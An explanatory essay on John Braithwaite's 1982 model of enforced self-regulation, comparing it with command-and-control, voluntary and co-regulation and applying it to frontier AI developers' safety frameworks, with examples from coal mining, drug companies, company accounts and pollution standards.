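# Enforced self-regulation: Braithwaite's model and its use for AI developers' codes of conduct

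## Who writes the rules: government, industry or the firm

Under enforced self-regulation, the law requires each firm to write its own rules, which a government agency approves or sends back as too weak. The firm then polices itself under government audit, and breaking its own rules is illegal. John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist who had spent four years researching corporate crime, proposed the strategy in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982). He called the idea "impractical", in quotation marks, and argued that the control of companies had failed badly enough for impractical ideas to deserve a hearing.

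Since September 2023 AI companies have been publishing safety rules for their own models, at first with no legal duty to do so. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to write such rules, publish them and comply with them. How close this comes to Braithwaite's scheme depends on how the work of making and enforcing the rules is divided, which is easier to see in older fields than in AI.

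### Four jobs and who does them

Every regulatory scheme involves four jobs: writing the rules, deciding whether they are strict enough to approve, checking whether firms follow them, and punishing the firms that don't. Arguments about "regulation" versus "self-regulation" often treat these as a single job, as if either government or business had to do all four.

Under command-and-control regulation, government itself writes one set of detailed rules for all firms, inspects the firms and punishes breaches. The United States regulates workplace safety this way. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a federal agency, has one standard for ladders on construction sites and another for protection against falls, and both apply to a builder with three employees as well as to one with three thousand. OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics* lists both among the ten standards for which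 the agency cited employers most often in fiscal year 2024.

Under voluntary self-regulation, firms or their associations write and enforce their own rules, and no law obliges them to. One example is British advertising outside television and radio, which the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) says includes newspapers, posters, websites, social media and cinema. The advertising industry set up and funds the ASA, but the ASA is independent of advertisers. An industry committee writes the code, and the ASA investigates complaints and rules on whether an advertisement must be changed or withdrawn. The ASA's *Self-regulation and co-regulation* gives the industry's motives: public trust in advertisements is good for business, a common code stops competitors from cheating one another, and the system costs advertisers less than going to court. Misleading advertising is illegal whatever the code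 contains, and the ASA can refer a persistent offender to Trading Standards, the public officials who enforce consumer law.

In co-regulation, an industry has a common code that it negotiates with government, or that government oversees or approves. British television and radio advertising moved to this arrangement in November 2004. Until then Ofcom, the communications regulator, had policed it directly. Now an industry committee writes and maintains the broadcast code, Ofcom approves major changes, and the ASA handles the daily work under contract. The ASA can refer a broadcaster to Ofcom for further action, though it describes this as extremely rare. Someone who complains about a campaign on both posters and television deals with one body and gets one decision, and may not learn that a regulator with legal powers backs the rules for the television part.

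Enforced self-regulation requires each firm to write its own rules, rather than having its trade association write them.

| Type of regulation | Writes the rules | Approves them | Checks compliance | Punishes breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-and-control (US workplace safety) | Government | Government | Government inspectors | Government |
| Voluntary self-regulation (UK posters, press and online advertising) | Industry committee | Nobody outside the industry | ASA | ASA rulings; Trading Standards for persistent offenders |
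| Co-regulation (UK television and radio advertising) | Industry committee | Ofcom, for major changes | ASA | ASA rulings; Ofcom in rare cases |
| Enforced self-regulation (Braithwaite's proposal) | Each firm | Government agency | The firm's own inspectors, under government audit | The firm's own discipline; government, for breaches of the firm's rules |

In *Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* (2008), Ofcom examined existing schemes in communications, advertising, energy and banking to work out when a government should leave regulation to industry. It concluded that industry schemes work best where the industry's incentives match the public's, and are unlikely to work where a single company gains by staying out, or by joining and then ignoring the code. Many dangerous industries fail this test, but advertising passes it fairly comfortably, since every advertiser loses something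 when the public stops believing advertisements.

### What government lacks and what the firm lacks

One difficulty with leaving everything to government is that it has too few inspectors. OSHA and its partner agencies in the states have about 1,850 inspectors for more than 8 million worksites. Federal inspectors made 34,696 inspections in fiscal year 2024, or about one for every 230 worksites, not counting inspections by the state agencies. Staffing has since become worse. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority* (2026) reported that OSHA had lost more than 180 inspectors in a year and had one for every 84,000 workers. Braithwaite's 1982 article held that governments could and should improve their inspection programmes, but that tight budgets would always keep them below a satisfactory level.

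Sparse inspection does not necessarily mean that regulation has failed. By OSHA's figures, deaths at work in the United States fell from about 38 a day in 1970 to 15 a day in 2023. OSHA also credits employers, unions and safety professionals, and the totals cannot separate the effect of its rules from other causes, such as fewer people working in heavy industry. Still, the decline is evidence against any claim that command-and-control regulation achieves nothing.

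Government also lacks knowledge, and more inspectors would only partly fix that. An executive at an American drug company told Braithwaite that its staff had instructions to answer questions from inspectors of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines, but to volunteer nothing. The company's own compliance staff, by contrast, "can ask anyone anything and expect an answer." Braithwaite had often promised interviewees confidentiality, so nobody can check the remark, and one executive's account may not be typical of the industry. Still, it describes how outside inspectors depend on people who have reasons to keep quiet, which a larger inspection budget would not change.

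The firm knows more than government does, and may also have better-trained inspectors and better access to its own premises. But it lacks sufficient reason to use these advantages. In Braithwaite's phrase, companies may be "more capable" than government of regulating their business without being "more willing". A voluntary programme will stop violations that lose the company money or cost nothing to stop, and even a few that are profitable in the short run. One quality control director threw away a batch of drugs that was slightly too strong, to teach employees that specifications were serious, although the FDA would probably never have noticed. For other violations, Braithwaite thought, managers commonly ignore what their compliance staff recommend.

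Enforced self-regulation is meant to escape a dilemma over who should write the rules. The people best able to write a good rule for a factory or laboratory profit if the rule is weak. The officials who want a strict rule know too little to write it well and visit too rarely to enforce it.

### Why general rules turn out vague or very long

The shortage of knowledge affects the wording of rules as well as their enforcement. A general rule has to fit every firm it covers, and there are two usual ways to make it fit.

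Braithwaite uses company accounts as his example. Firms can use misleading accounts to hide assets and evade tax, so most countries prosecute companies whose accounts are not "true and fair" or do not follow accepted standards. Wording that broad covers every company, but it makes violations hard to prove, because accountants disagree about what is true and fair, and a company on trial can easily find an eminent one to defend its methods.

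The prosecutor can then ask the legislature for a tighter rule. But a detailed accounting rule has to suit companies of every size and kind, from backyard businesses to multinationals, and banks, manufacturers and holding companies each need their own clauses. Managers also use the accounts to run the business, and accounts designed wholly for the state would serve them less well. Braithwaite wrote that legislatures around the world had therefore mostly settled for vague accounting rules. In other fields, regulators had instead produced rules "gargantuan in length and complexity".

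A rule written for thousands of firms is slow to change, because the drafters must consider how each amendment would affect all of them, and because other companies will cite any exception made for one. A hurried amendment that closes one loophole may give lawyers an argument for opening another. Rules that require every firm to install a particular device can also hold back the best firms, which might otherwise have installed something better.

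The case for letting firms write their own rules is stronger when the firms differ more from one another, or when their technology changes faster than officials can redraft the rules. Ladders, by contrast, are much the same on every building site, so a single standard can be both short and exact, and firms don't need their own ladder codes.

### Frontier AI developers and their safety frameworks

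Rapid change is the condition that matters most for AI. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide variety of tasks. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier systems as those that match or exceed the most advanced systems in existence, so the systems that qualify change as the technology advances. Newer models have displaced all three of the paper's mid-2024 examples, which were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra.

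A safety framework is a developer's own document stating which dangers it tests for, what results count as serious and what it will then do. For example, one entry in the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR reproduces, covers the danger that a model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI treats the risk as "High" if the model can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) in creating a known threat. Assistance is "counterfactual" if it goes beyond what the same person could have got from the tools available in 2021. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

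The entry is far more specific than an instruction to build safe AI, but what it requires depends on the words "meaningful" and "sufficiently". Under a purely voluntary framework, the company that wrote those words also decides what they mean. A rule that one firm writes for itself can be precise because it only has to fit that firm, but nothing requires it to be precise, and it can end up as open to interpretation as "true and fair".

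Government would not find the drafting any easier. Schuett and colleagues describe for AI much the same choice between principles and rules that Braithwaite described for accounts. A principle such as "AI systems should be safe and secure" survives technical change but leaves developers uncertain and costs more to enforce. A specific rule might require developers to train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgments of a model's answers to adjust its behaviour. An inspector could check this quite easily, but the rule may become outdated as developers adopt better methods, and firms may comply without becoming safer. Legislators also cannot simply attach duties in advance to models with some dangerous ability, because abilities can appear unexpectedly during training.

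Letting developers write their own rules is also risky. Schuett and colleagues argue that market incentives push developers to spend too little on safety, particularly if they believe that the first to succeed will take the whole market. Much of the harm from an accident or misuse would fall on outsiders, and it could exceed what the developer could pay in compensation. By Ofcom's standard, these conditions are poorly suited to voluntary self-regulation, because a developer that skips a slow and expensive test can release its model sooner than a rival that runs it.

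AI differs from the industries that Braithwaite studied in two ways. First, only a handful of developers are at the frontier at any time, so a regulator would not have to spread its inspectors over millions of sites, though it would still lack expertise and access to information. Second, the developer's knowledge advantage is smaller. A developer writing its own rules is better informed than the government, but it is partly guessing. A drug company knows what a full-strength tablet contains, whereas Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and that many of the practices for controlling them are still at an early stage.

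They recommend starting with broad principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, quickly building up regulators' expertise, and moving towards specific rules over time. They state that this recommendation assumes regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules themselves. They accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be preferable if that assumption is wrong. Braithwaite's model, in which the firm drafts the rules and the agency approves or refuses them, depends on the same assumption.

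## Braithwaite's 1982 model, step by step

Braithwaite described his scheme in enough detail to show who would do what, but he did not draft a bill, and he closed with a list of legal questions he had left open. The scheme has eight elements. Four concern making the rules: each firm's duty to write them, a legislated minimum, public comment, and approval by an agency. The other four concern enforcement: a compliance group inside the firm, a duty to report advice that management has overruled, government audits with spot inspections, and punishment for breaking the firm's own rules.

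"Enforced" has two meanings in this model, as Ayres and Braithwaite explained in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which repeats much of the 1982 article. The state requires the firm to regulate itself, and it can also enforce the rules the firm has written.

### The duty to write rules

Government would compel both a self-employed chemicals wholesaler and DuPont to write environmental rules, but the wholesaler's could be much simpler.

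If firms are punished only for breaking their own rules, they can escape punishment by having none. Braithwaite's remedy is to make the penalty for having no rules heavier than the penalty for breaking them. If the fine were instead $1 million for breaking rules and only $100,000 for never writing any, a firm that expected to break its rules would do better to write none. Even with Braithwaite's remedy, a firm could avoid the heavier penalty by submitting a page of empty sentences, and only the agency's power to refuse weak rules deals with that.

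### The legislated minimum

The legislature sets a minimum, and the agency may not approve rules that fall below it. A minimum for a whole industry could easily be as vague as the general rules it is meant to replace. Braithwaite used American coal mining to show that a broad minimum could still have substance. In each of his versions of the minimum, Congress tells the Mine Safety and Health Administration which company rules it may accept.

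The simplest version uses an existing statute as the baseline. Congress could declare that the Federal Coal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 guaranteed too little protection, and forbid the agency to approve a company's rules unless they were likely to achieve better results. Congress could also refuse to accept current industry practice as good enough. In 1974, the death rate at work among underground miners was 0.75 per thousand in the United States and 0.19 per thousand in Britain, so rules that only matched ordinary American practice would have left American miners about four times as likely to die at work as British miners.

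In a third version, Congress sets a target. It could direct the agency to approve rules with the aim of halving deaths and injuries in coal mines by a certain year, or it could base the target on the records of the safest companies. A presidential commission had found that for every 200,000 hours worked underground, roughly what a hundred full-time employees work in a year, Westmoreland Coal had 21 injuries causing lost workdays and United States Steel had 3. Five of the twenty largest producers had fewer than 6, which showed that such a rate was attainable. Congress could therefore tell the agency to approve a company's rules only if it expected them to bring the company below 6 as well.

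Some fields have no such simple measure. For company accounts, Braithwaite suggested a list of criteria that every firm's rules must satisfy. For the environment, the legislature might define a level of ecological threat that is intolerable in all circumstances. It might also set a range of cost-benefit ratios for the rules that firms propose. A hypothetical statute could require the agency to demand every precaution worth at least twice its cost, forbid it to demand any precaution worth less than its cost, and let it decide the cases in between.

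Some of these minimums are much harder to apply than others. An official can compare a company's rules with a statute, but to apply an injury target, the official has to predict how many miners will get hurt under those rules, which depends on whether anyone follows them. Braithwaite therefore wanted the agency to judge a company's enforcement along with its rules. If the prediction proves wrong, a company that followed its approved rules has not broken the law, and the agency that approved them is at fault. He relied on the legislature to deal firmly with an agency that ignored the minimum, but did not specify how.

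### Public comment

Before the agency decides, citizens' groups and other interested parties can comment on the proposed rules, which gives officials a view from someone other than the firm. Braithwaite took this step from existing American procedure, in which people send written comments to an agency that is making a rule or testify at a hearing. He wanted government only to encourage comment. If nobody responds, the agency decides based on the firm's text alone, and if it disregards a good objection, the article provides no further remedy for the objector. The 1992 book gave outside groups a much larger role.

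Comment also takes time. Braithwaite cited figures from the Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed American nuclear power stations in 1973. That year, it took an average of six months to approve a construction permit when only the applicant took part, and 29 months when an outside party had full standing in the case. Opponents probably fought the most doubtful projects, so the gap may overstate how much delay participation causes. Delay is still a concern for a scheme in which an agency would have to consider every firm's rules separately.

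### Approval

The agency then approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. Once approved, the rules go into a public register, and a prosecutor can use them.

Braithwaite expected some firms to fear the cost of strict rules and propose weak ones, leading to lengthy redrafting and negotiation. Meanwhile, firms with acceptable rules would already be following them, whereas under ordinary regulation every firm waits for the final text. Even a reluctant firm might be following rules that were better than its old ones, though still not good enough.

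Braithwaite says little in the article about what happens if a firm and the government fail to agree on rules. He sets no deadline for agreement and does not specify which rules bind a firm that keeps submitting inadequate drafts. Such a firm could benefit from the delay. The heavy penalty for having no rules might stop this if a rejected draft counts as having no rules, but Braithwaite did not settle whether it does. One solution is default rules written by government, which the 1992 book proposed.

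### The compliance group

Each company must set up and pay for a group of inspectors who check whether its staff follow the rules. When the inspectors find a violation, they recommend how to correct it and whom to discipline. They must be independent of the managers whose output they inspect.

Braithwaite took the arrangements for independence largely from the drug companies he had studied. A marketing manager whose biggest customer is threatening to leave may press the quality control manager to pass a batch that is almost acceptable. In some American companies, the quality control director made a signed, written decision on every batch, and only the company's president could overrule it, also in writing. The president rarely has reason to overrule, because one batch matters little to the president, while personally releasing a batch that injured customers could have terrible consequences.

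In a company with several subsidiaries, each subsidiary's head of compliance would answer to a superior in the compliance group. That superior, not the subsidiary's chief executive, would hire and fire them and set their bonus. For workplace safety, the group could include workers or union representatives, who are less likely to trade their own safety for profit. They would serve only short terms, so that management had less time to win them over. Braithwaite also thought it might be desirable to require a company to tell the agency whenever it dismissed a compliance director, and why. Early readers of the article doubted the independence of these groups more than anything else in it.

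### The duty to report overruled advice

A compliance group can only make recommendations, which management may refuse. If management refuses, the director of compliance must report the refusal to the agency. Failing to report it is a crime.

Suppose a chemical company's approved rules require it to stop a reactor whenever a pressure alarm fails, and the compliance group finds that a supervisor kept one running all night after its alarm failed. The group recommends that the company repair the alarm and discipline the supervisor. If management does both, the group's report stays inside the company. If management keeps the reactor running, or repairs the alarm but does not discipline the supervisor, the group's director has to tell the agency.

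The agency would not see the group's routine reports, even though many of them would describe violations of the law. Braithwaite admitted that this put government in an ethical dilemma. He accepted it because he believed that inspectors write frankly only if they can write in private, and that without frank reports most of the offences would go unnoticed. The company keeps this privacy only while it follows the group's advice, and government inspectors can and should still prosecute if they discover an uncorrected violation on their own.

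Finding an offence would also let the agency catch a director who stayed silent. It would subpoena the compliance group's reports to see whether the group had known. The director would be liable if the group had reported the violation, management had done nothing, and the agency had not been told. Braithwaite thought a few prosecutions would be enough to make directors put the company's head "on the chopping block" rather than their own. He also suggested that each director sign a quarterly declaration that the company had corrected every violation the group found and followed every recommendation to discipline someone, except those the director had reported to the agency. Signing would make it hard for a director to claim later that a matter had been overlooked.

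Milder options included a duty to report refusals to the board or to a committee of outside directors. Braithwaite considered these weaker, and a board may indeed share management's reasons for refusing. But even the criminal duty covers only what the group has discovered, so its director can avoid having anything to report by not looking for violations.

### Government audit and spot inspection

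The agency's inspectors spend most of their time on the compliance group. They check that it is independent and audit its efficiency and toughness. Braithwaite wanted them to pay particular attention to how many violators each company had disciplined, and to keep statistics on how often it had used each punishment, from suspending a bonus to dismissal or referral for prosecution.

Such figures are hard to interpret alone, because a company that disciplines very few people may have either obedient staff or a lax compliance group. This is one reason the agency needs the other half of this element, occasional spot inspections of factories, mines or laboratories. If inspectors find violations that the group missed, they have evidence against the group that they could not get from its own records.

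A company that does badly or regularly ignores its compliance group comes under special scrutiny, and the agency concentrates its few prosecutors on such companies. Companies with effective groups get fewer inspections. Braithwaite insisted that he was proposing to move money from direct inspection to audits, not to add a second layer of regulation.

Braithwaite had heard from executives at SmithKline, an American drug company, how an agency could discourage self-policing. In 1979 an employee found contaminants in two of SmithKline's nasal sprays during the company's own checks. The company treated the employee as something of a hero, notified the FDA and recalled 1.2 million bottles. The FDA then issued a press release that, according to the executives, gave the impression that the agency had found the problem and forced the recall.

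### Punishment for breaking one's own rules

Once the agency has approved a company's rules, breaking them is an offence. Most violations would end in discipline inside the company. The agency would particularly prosecute companies that subverted their compliance groups. In those cases, the director's report would help the prosecution by showing that management knew about the violation and refused to act, and by identifying the employees most worth calling as witnesses.

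A company with stricter rules than its rival can therefore be prosecuted for something the rival does legally. This gives every company a reason to promise as little as the agency will accept. Of the eight elements, only the legislated minimum and the agency's approval directly counter this incentive, though public comment may help. If the agency approves weak rules, the compliance group, the director's duty and the audits all enforce them.

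Braithwaite did not explain how the legislature would set penalties, or whether the scheme would survive a challenge under the American constitution. He did see that the law would need its own standard of criminal intent, since companies might otherwise write their own. A company could, for instance, draft a rule that counts as broken only if a senior manager meant to break it.

### Company accounts as a worked example

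Braithwaite would replace the general duty to keep "true and fair" accounts with accounting rules that each company writes for itself. The rules would have to suit how the company runs its business while keeping its accounts publicly accountable and acceptably comparable with those of other companies. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would approve the rules against criteria listed by Congress, and investors could read the rules. Each company would have an internal audit group as well as the usual outside auditors. Any departure from the rules would then be, by definition, an unacceptable accounting practice, and punishable.

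A hypothetical company builds bridges, each of which takes four years, and must decide when to count the price of a bridge as income. In a bad year, it counts half the price of a bridge it has barely begun. It is charged with publishing accounts that are not true and fair. An eminent accountant testifies in its defence that the method is aggressive but respectable. The prosecution's accountant disagrees, and the court is left with a reasonable doubt.

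Now suppose the company has an approved rule that it counts income from a bridge only when the client's engineer has certified a stage of the work as complete. The prosecutor needs the dates on which the company recorded the income and the engineer signed the certificate. If the company recorded the income in March and the engineer signed in July, the company broke its rule, and the opinions of eminent accountants no longer matter much. The rule would be useless to a supermarket, which is paid at the till, but the supermarket does not have to adopt it.

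The SEC still has to decide what is fair, but it does so when it approves the rule, instead of a court doing so after a dispute. This is easier to manage than a trial, but a mistake does more harm. If the SEC approves a rule that makes a company's results look better than they are, the company can legally publish misleading accounts by following it. Companies may also be harder to compare, since investors would have to read a different set of rules for each. Braithwaite asked for "acceptable comparability" but did not define it.

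### Why the agency need not demand the same of every firm

The legislated minimum applies to all firms, and for some hazards Braithwaite wanted a single national limit. He thought a mine unable to meet the limit on coal dust should go out of business. Otherwise, he did not want the agency to make firms' rules as similar as possible. His reason came from the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser, who had argued in 1979 that a stricter standard can lead to a worse result.

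Their argument starts from how a firm decides whether to comply. *Making Things Stick* (Heyes 1998), a survey of research on environmental enforcement, gives the usual model. A firm that cares only about profit complies if the cost of complying is no more than the expected penalty, which is the probability that the government catches it multiplied by the fine. As a standard becomes stricter, the cost of complying rises steeply, while the expected penalty stays about the same. Firms that continue to comply perform better than before, but others stop complying and risk the penalty. Past some point, a stricter standard therefore makes overall performance worse.

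In an invented example, a standard requires two plants to each cut pollution by *s* units. This costs *s* at Plant A, which is modern, and 2*s* at Plant B, which is old. A plant that does not comply has a one in ten chance of being caught and fined 100, so its expected penalty is 10. It cuts nothing, because the fine is the same however far it misses the standard.

Plant A complies as long as *s* is no more than 10. Plant B complies only if 2*s* is no more than 10, so only if *s* is no more than 5. Up to a standard of 5, both plants comply and the total cut is 2*s*. Above 5 and up to 10, only A complies and the total cut is *s*. The total cut is at most 10 in both ranges. Above 10, neither plant complies.

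| Standard for A | Standard for B | A cuts | B cuts | Total cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 15 |

If both plants face the same standard, the total cut is at most 10. Tightening that standard from 5 to 6 reduces the total from 10 to 6. With a standard of 10 for A and 5 for B, the total is 15, and each plant spends 10, the most it will spend before it prefers to risk the fine. Under enforced self-regulation, the agency could approve different rules for the two plants. Braithwaite noted that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already did something similar when it required tighter emission controls on new cars than on cars already on the road.

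The example depends heavily on the fixed penalty. Suppose instead that the expected penalty were 3 for every unit by which a plant missed its standard. Cutting a unit costs A only 1 and B only 2, so both would comply with any standard, and an equal standard of 10 would achieve a total cut of 20. Jones (1989), in *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, made the general objection that Viscusi and Zeckhauser's case for looser standards depends on how the penalty varies with the violation. Jones reviewed American inspection and penalty policies, found many in which the expected penalty was not fixed, and concluded that under then recent environmental statutes an agency short of resources should make its standards stricter.

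But American law limits how far penalties can rise. Viscusi (2023), in *A Balanced Prescription for More Effective Environmental Regulations*, reported that fines under the Clean Air Act could not exceed $51,796 a day or $414,364 in total. He compared such limits with the $11 million value that the EPA uses for each expected death in its calculations. A polluter that has reached the limit pays nothing more for polluting further, as in the example. Jones's objection can still apply below the limit, so whether unequal standards reduce pollution depends on the statute.

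Stricter standards can also backfire through the courts. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, describes a 1989 model by the economist Kambhu in which a firm can reduce its fines by polluting less or by hiring better lawyers. A stricter standard raises the fine at stake, which makes lawyers a better investment, so a firm already breaking the standard may pollute more. The result is this clear-cut only because Kambhu assumed fines rise in proportion to the violation, but Heyes considers the basic insight useful.

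The agency would also need to know how much compliance costs each plant. Plant A would prefer B's standard, so it has a reason to exaggerate its costs when it proposes its rules. An agency that cannot detect the exaggeration may give both plants a standard of 5, which brings the total back to 10.

### Small and medium-sized firms

Firms below a certain size cannot support a compliance group that is both workable and independent. Braithwaite kept direct government inspection for these firms, partly to catch operators who deliberately work at the edge of the law. He suggested that medium-sized firms might choose whether to join the scheme, but he gave no figures to separate small, medium and large firms.

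A firm without a compliance group could still write its own rules and have them approved, but government inspectors would enforce them. If it did not want to write its own, it could choose one of several standard packages the agency would offer for different types of company, or copy another company's rules from the public register. For a small firm, the scheme might therefore be close to ordinary regulation, with a little more choice of rules.

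### The four kinds of regulation compared

A government can hand over one regulatory job and keep another, as the case of small firms shows. *Responsive Regulation* treats enforced self-regulation as a form of subcontracting, in which a firm may take over any or all of the rule-writing, monitoring and punishing.

Co-regulation divides the jobs differently, because government deals with an industry as a whole. One of the book's examples is a code for computerised checkouts in Australian supermarkets, which the retailers' association negotiated with consumer groups and the Trade Practices Commission, a government agency. Shoppers who find they were charged the wrong price for a product get it free, so they do much of the checking, and the penalty doesn't require a prosecutor. For the retailers, the code reduced the threat of a law requiring them to put a price on every item.

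| Job | Command-and-control | Voluntary self-regulation | Co-regulation | Enforced self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | Government writes one set for all firms | Firms or their association write them, with no duty to do so | The industry writes a common code, often in negotiation with government | Each firm must write its own, and faces a heavier penalty for having none than for breaking them |
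| Deciding whether they are strict enough | Government, as it writes them | The firms or their association | Government oversees or approves the code | An agency approves or returns each firm's rules, after public comment and against a legislated minimum |
| Checking compliance | Government inspectors | The firm or the association | Mainly the industry, sometimes its customers, with government oversight | The firm's compliance group, which the agency audits and tests with spot inspections; government inspectors in small firms |
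| Punishing breaches | Government prosecutes or fines | The firm or the association applies its own sanctions | The industry's sanctions come first, with government in reserve | The firm disciplines its staff; government prosecutes breaches of the firm's rules, and directors who hide a refusal to correct them |

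## The arguments of 1982 and the industries behind them

No government had tried the whole scheme when Braithwaite proposed it. He based his argument on interviews with company executives and on a handful of industries where governments already used parts of it.

### The interviews

Braithwaite had interviewed more than 200 senior executives in fifty transnational companies, as well as many government officials, partly with his colleague Brent Fisse. For *Corporate Crime in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Braithwaite, 1984), he interviewed 131 executives in the United States, Australia, Mexico, Guatemala and the United Kingdom. The magazine Multinational Monitor (1984) put the number of drug companies at 32.

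This evidence has limits besides confidentiality. The companies were large, and Braithwaite described the ones with impressive inspection teams as "more reputable". Executives also had reason to speak well of their own arrangements. One American compliance executive told him that employees saw the company's inspectors as part of the same family. When Braithwaite put this idea to the production manager of another company's subsidiary in Guatemala, the manager thought of the auditors from headquarters as "a pain in the ass".

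The interviews are better evidence of what a company's inspectors can do. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, three inspectors from headquarters came twice a year, unannounced, and usually stayed for more than a week. The government health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. Counting a week as five working days, the company's inspections usually took more than thirty inspector-days a year, compared with one for the government's.

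Company inspectors could also set traps and make discreet checks. A quality assurance manager suspected that laboratory staff who measured a drug at 80 per cent of its proper strength would assume the test was wrong and write down 100 per cent. The manager sometimes slipped weak samples into the batch to see whether staff would report them. Government inspectors had no legal authority to do this. At another company, a medical director suspected a scientist of running ten trials of a drug and inventing the results of another ninety. The director could quietly check how many animals had left the animal store and how much of the drug was gone. An outsider asking the same questions might have given the scientist time to pour the amount needed for the invented trials down the sink.

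Braithwaite compared inspection rates across many firms using figures for American securities dealers. In 1968 the National Association of Securities Dealers inspected the books of 45 per cent of its members for violations of federal rules. In 1969 the SEC inspected 5.5 per cent of the dealers who were not members. The association's rate was about eight times as high, but the figures cover different years and different groups of dealers, and they do not include what the inspectors found. The association was also inspecting its members, which is different from a firm inspecting itself.

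### What firm-written rules were supposed to improve

The claim that rules would fit each firm better rests partly on cases where government had failed to write a sensible rule. Australian health officials wanted slaughterhouses to wash their floors regularly to keep the meat clean. Safety officials wanted the floors dry because the workers carried sharp tools. The agencies could not agree, which helped neither workers nor consumers. Under enforced self-regulation, each slaughterhouse would propose its own washing rules after consulting its employees. The two agencies might still disagree, but a compromise for one slaughterhouse would be easier to accept because it would not bind the others.

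Braithwaite also found that the internal rules of the fifty companies "invariably" covered more hazards than government regulations did. If the law recognised such rules, it could cover hazards that no legislature had found time to address. However, a company may commit to less in its rules once it can be prosecuted for breaking them.

Rules can change quickly because each one applies to only one company. If researchers discovered that a chemical used in factories caused cancer, the government could tell every company to write stricter rules at once. A drug company that replaced an old test with a better check during production could change its rule immediately, since no other company could cite the change as a precedent.

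Braithwaite expected the same freedom to encourage innovation. Executives at the leading drug companies complained that the FDA's manufacturing and laboratory rules sometimes forced them to use second-best methods, though they had an interest in saying so. Braithwaite accepted that some of the companies' new methods would be worse than the old ones, and he relied on vigilant officials and victims' damages claims to limit the harm.

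Braithwaite's argument about commitment began with executives who treated safety as somebody else's job. One in Australia said that if the company fudged its research results, it was up to the Health Department to find out. An American executive admitted that when colleagues could not agree whether a drug was safe, they sometimes sent it to the FDA and let the agency decide. Braithwaite argued that companies that wrote the rules themselves would find it harder to blame a foolish law. He cited a review of research on organisations, which found that people accept decisions more readily, and carry them out better, when they have helped make them. But the people who draft a company's rules at headquarters are seldom the ones who must follow them. Braithwaite conceded that commitment would be weaker if the agency had rejected the company's first draft.

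One argument was that companies would pay for most of their own inspection. If taxpayers pay instead, the price of a dangerous product doesn't include its full cost to society, and people buy too much of it. In return, companies might save money by following one rulebook instead of both their own and the government's. For example, a Japanese drug company working in the United States might keep its own safety-testing system, which differed radically from the Western one.

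Finally, Braithwaite expected that the duty to report overruled advice would make compliance the easier choice for managers. His example was Allied Chemical, whose product Kepone polluted the James River in Virginia. Kepone earned the company $600,000 a year, but the pollution eventually cost it almost $30 million in fines, legal fees, settlements and voluntary repairs, or about fifty years of profit from Kepone. The chief executive did not know what Kepone was until the scandal broke. Braithwaite argued that a compliance group that threatened to go to the regulator would have forced the problem up to someone with reason to stop it. This is plausible, though it assumes that the group would have found the pollution and understood how serious it was.

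### Industries that already used parts of the model

Braithwaite reduced the model to two parts. Government enforces rules that a company wrote, and government requires the company to enforce rules internally and monitors how well the company does so. He found working examples of each part but no scheme that fully combined them.

| Existing scheme | Elements it had | Main elements it lacked |
|---|---|---|
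| Coal mine roof plans | Firm-written rules, minimum standard, comment by miners, approval, government inspection, punishment | Independent compliance group, duty to report overruled advice |
| Airline route approvals | Firm-written rules, approval, punishment | Compliance group required by law, duty to report overruled advice |
| Oil spill plans | Duty to write rules, punishment | Approval, compliance group, duty to report overruled advice |
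| Car emission certificates | Firm-written specifications, minimum standard, approval, punishment | Compliance group, duty to report overruled advice |
| Drug-testing laboratories | Internal compliance unit, government audit, punishment | Firm-written rules and their approval, duty to report overruled advice |

Coal mining had the most developed version of the model's first half, in which companies write their own rules and a regulator approves them. Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, a mine could ask to replace a general safety standard with its own method. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) could agree if the method gave miners at least as much protection, or if the general standard would make that mine less safe. MSHA had granted about 600 of these petitions by the time of the article. Each took roughly three days of one official's time, for a total of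 about eight years of work for one person. A mine that did not petition, or whose petition failed, stayed under the general standard, so it gained nothing by proposing an inadequate method.

Officials told Braithwaite that mines rarely broke the rules they had asked for, because the mines were committed to them. The agency had fined only a few mines. Rare fines may also mean that inspectors rarely checked for violations, and a mine that petitions for a rule is more likely to want it than one that is forced to write rules.

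Mine operators also submitted plans for holding up mine roofs, whose collapse was the leading cause of fatal accidents underground. The regulations set criteria for each common method of support, and an operator could devise another method if it protected miners equally well. Breaking an approved plan could lead to prison. A court sentenced an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to sixty days for failing to follow the company's roof plan, after a roof fall killed one miner and injured another. Braithwaite knew of no other executive who had gone to prison for breaking rules that a company wrote and the government approved.

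The arrangement was still in place in 2013. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Roof control plan-approval criteria* (2013) required officials to judge each mine's plan separately. It also allowed MSHA's district manager to require additional measures, or to approve a plan that did not meet the usual criteria if the plan would still control the roof.

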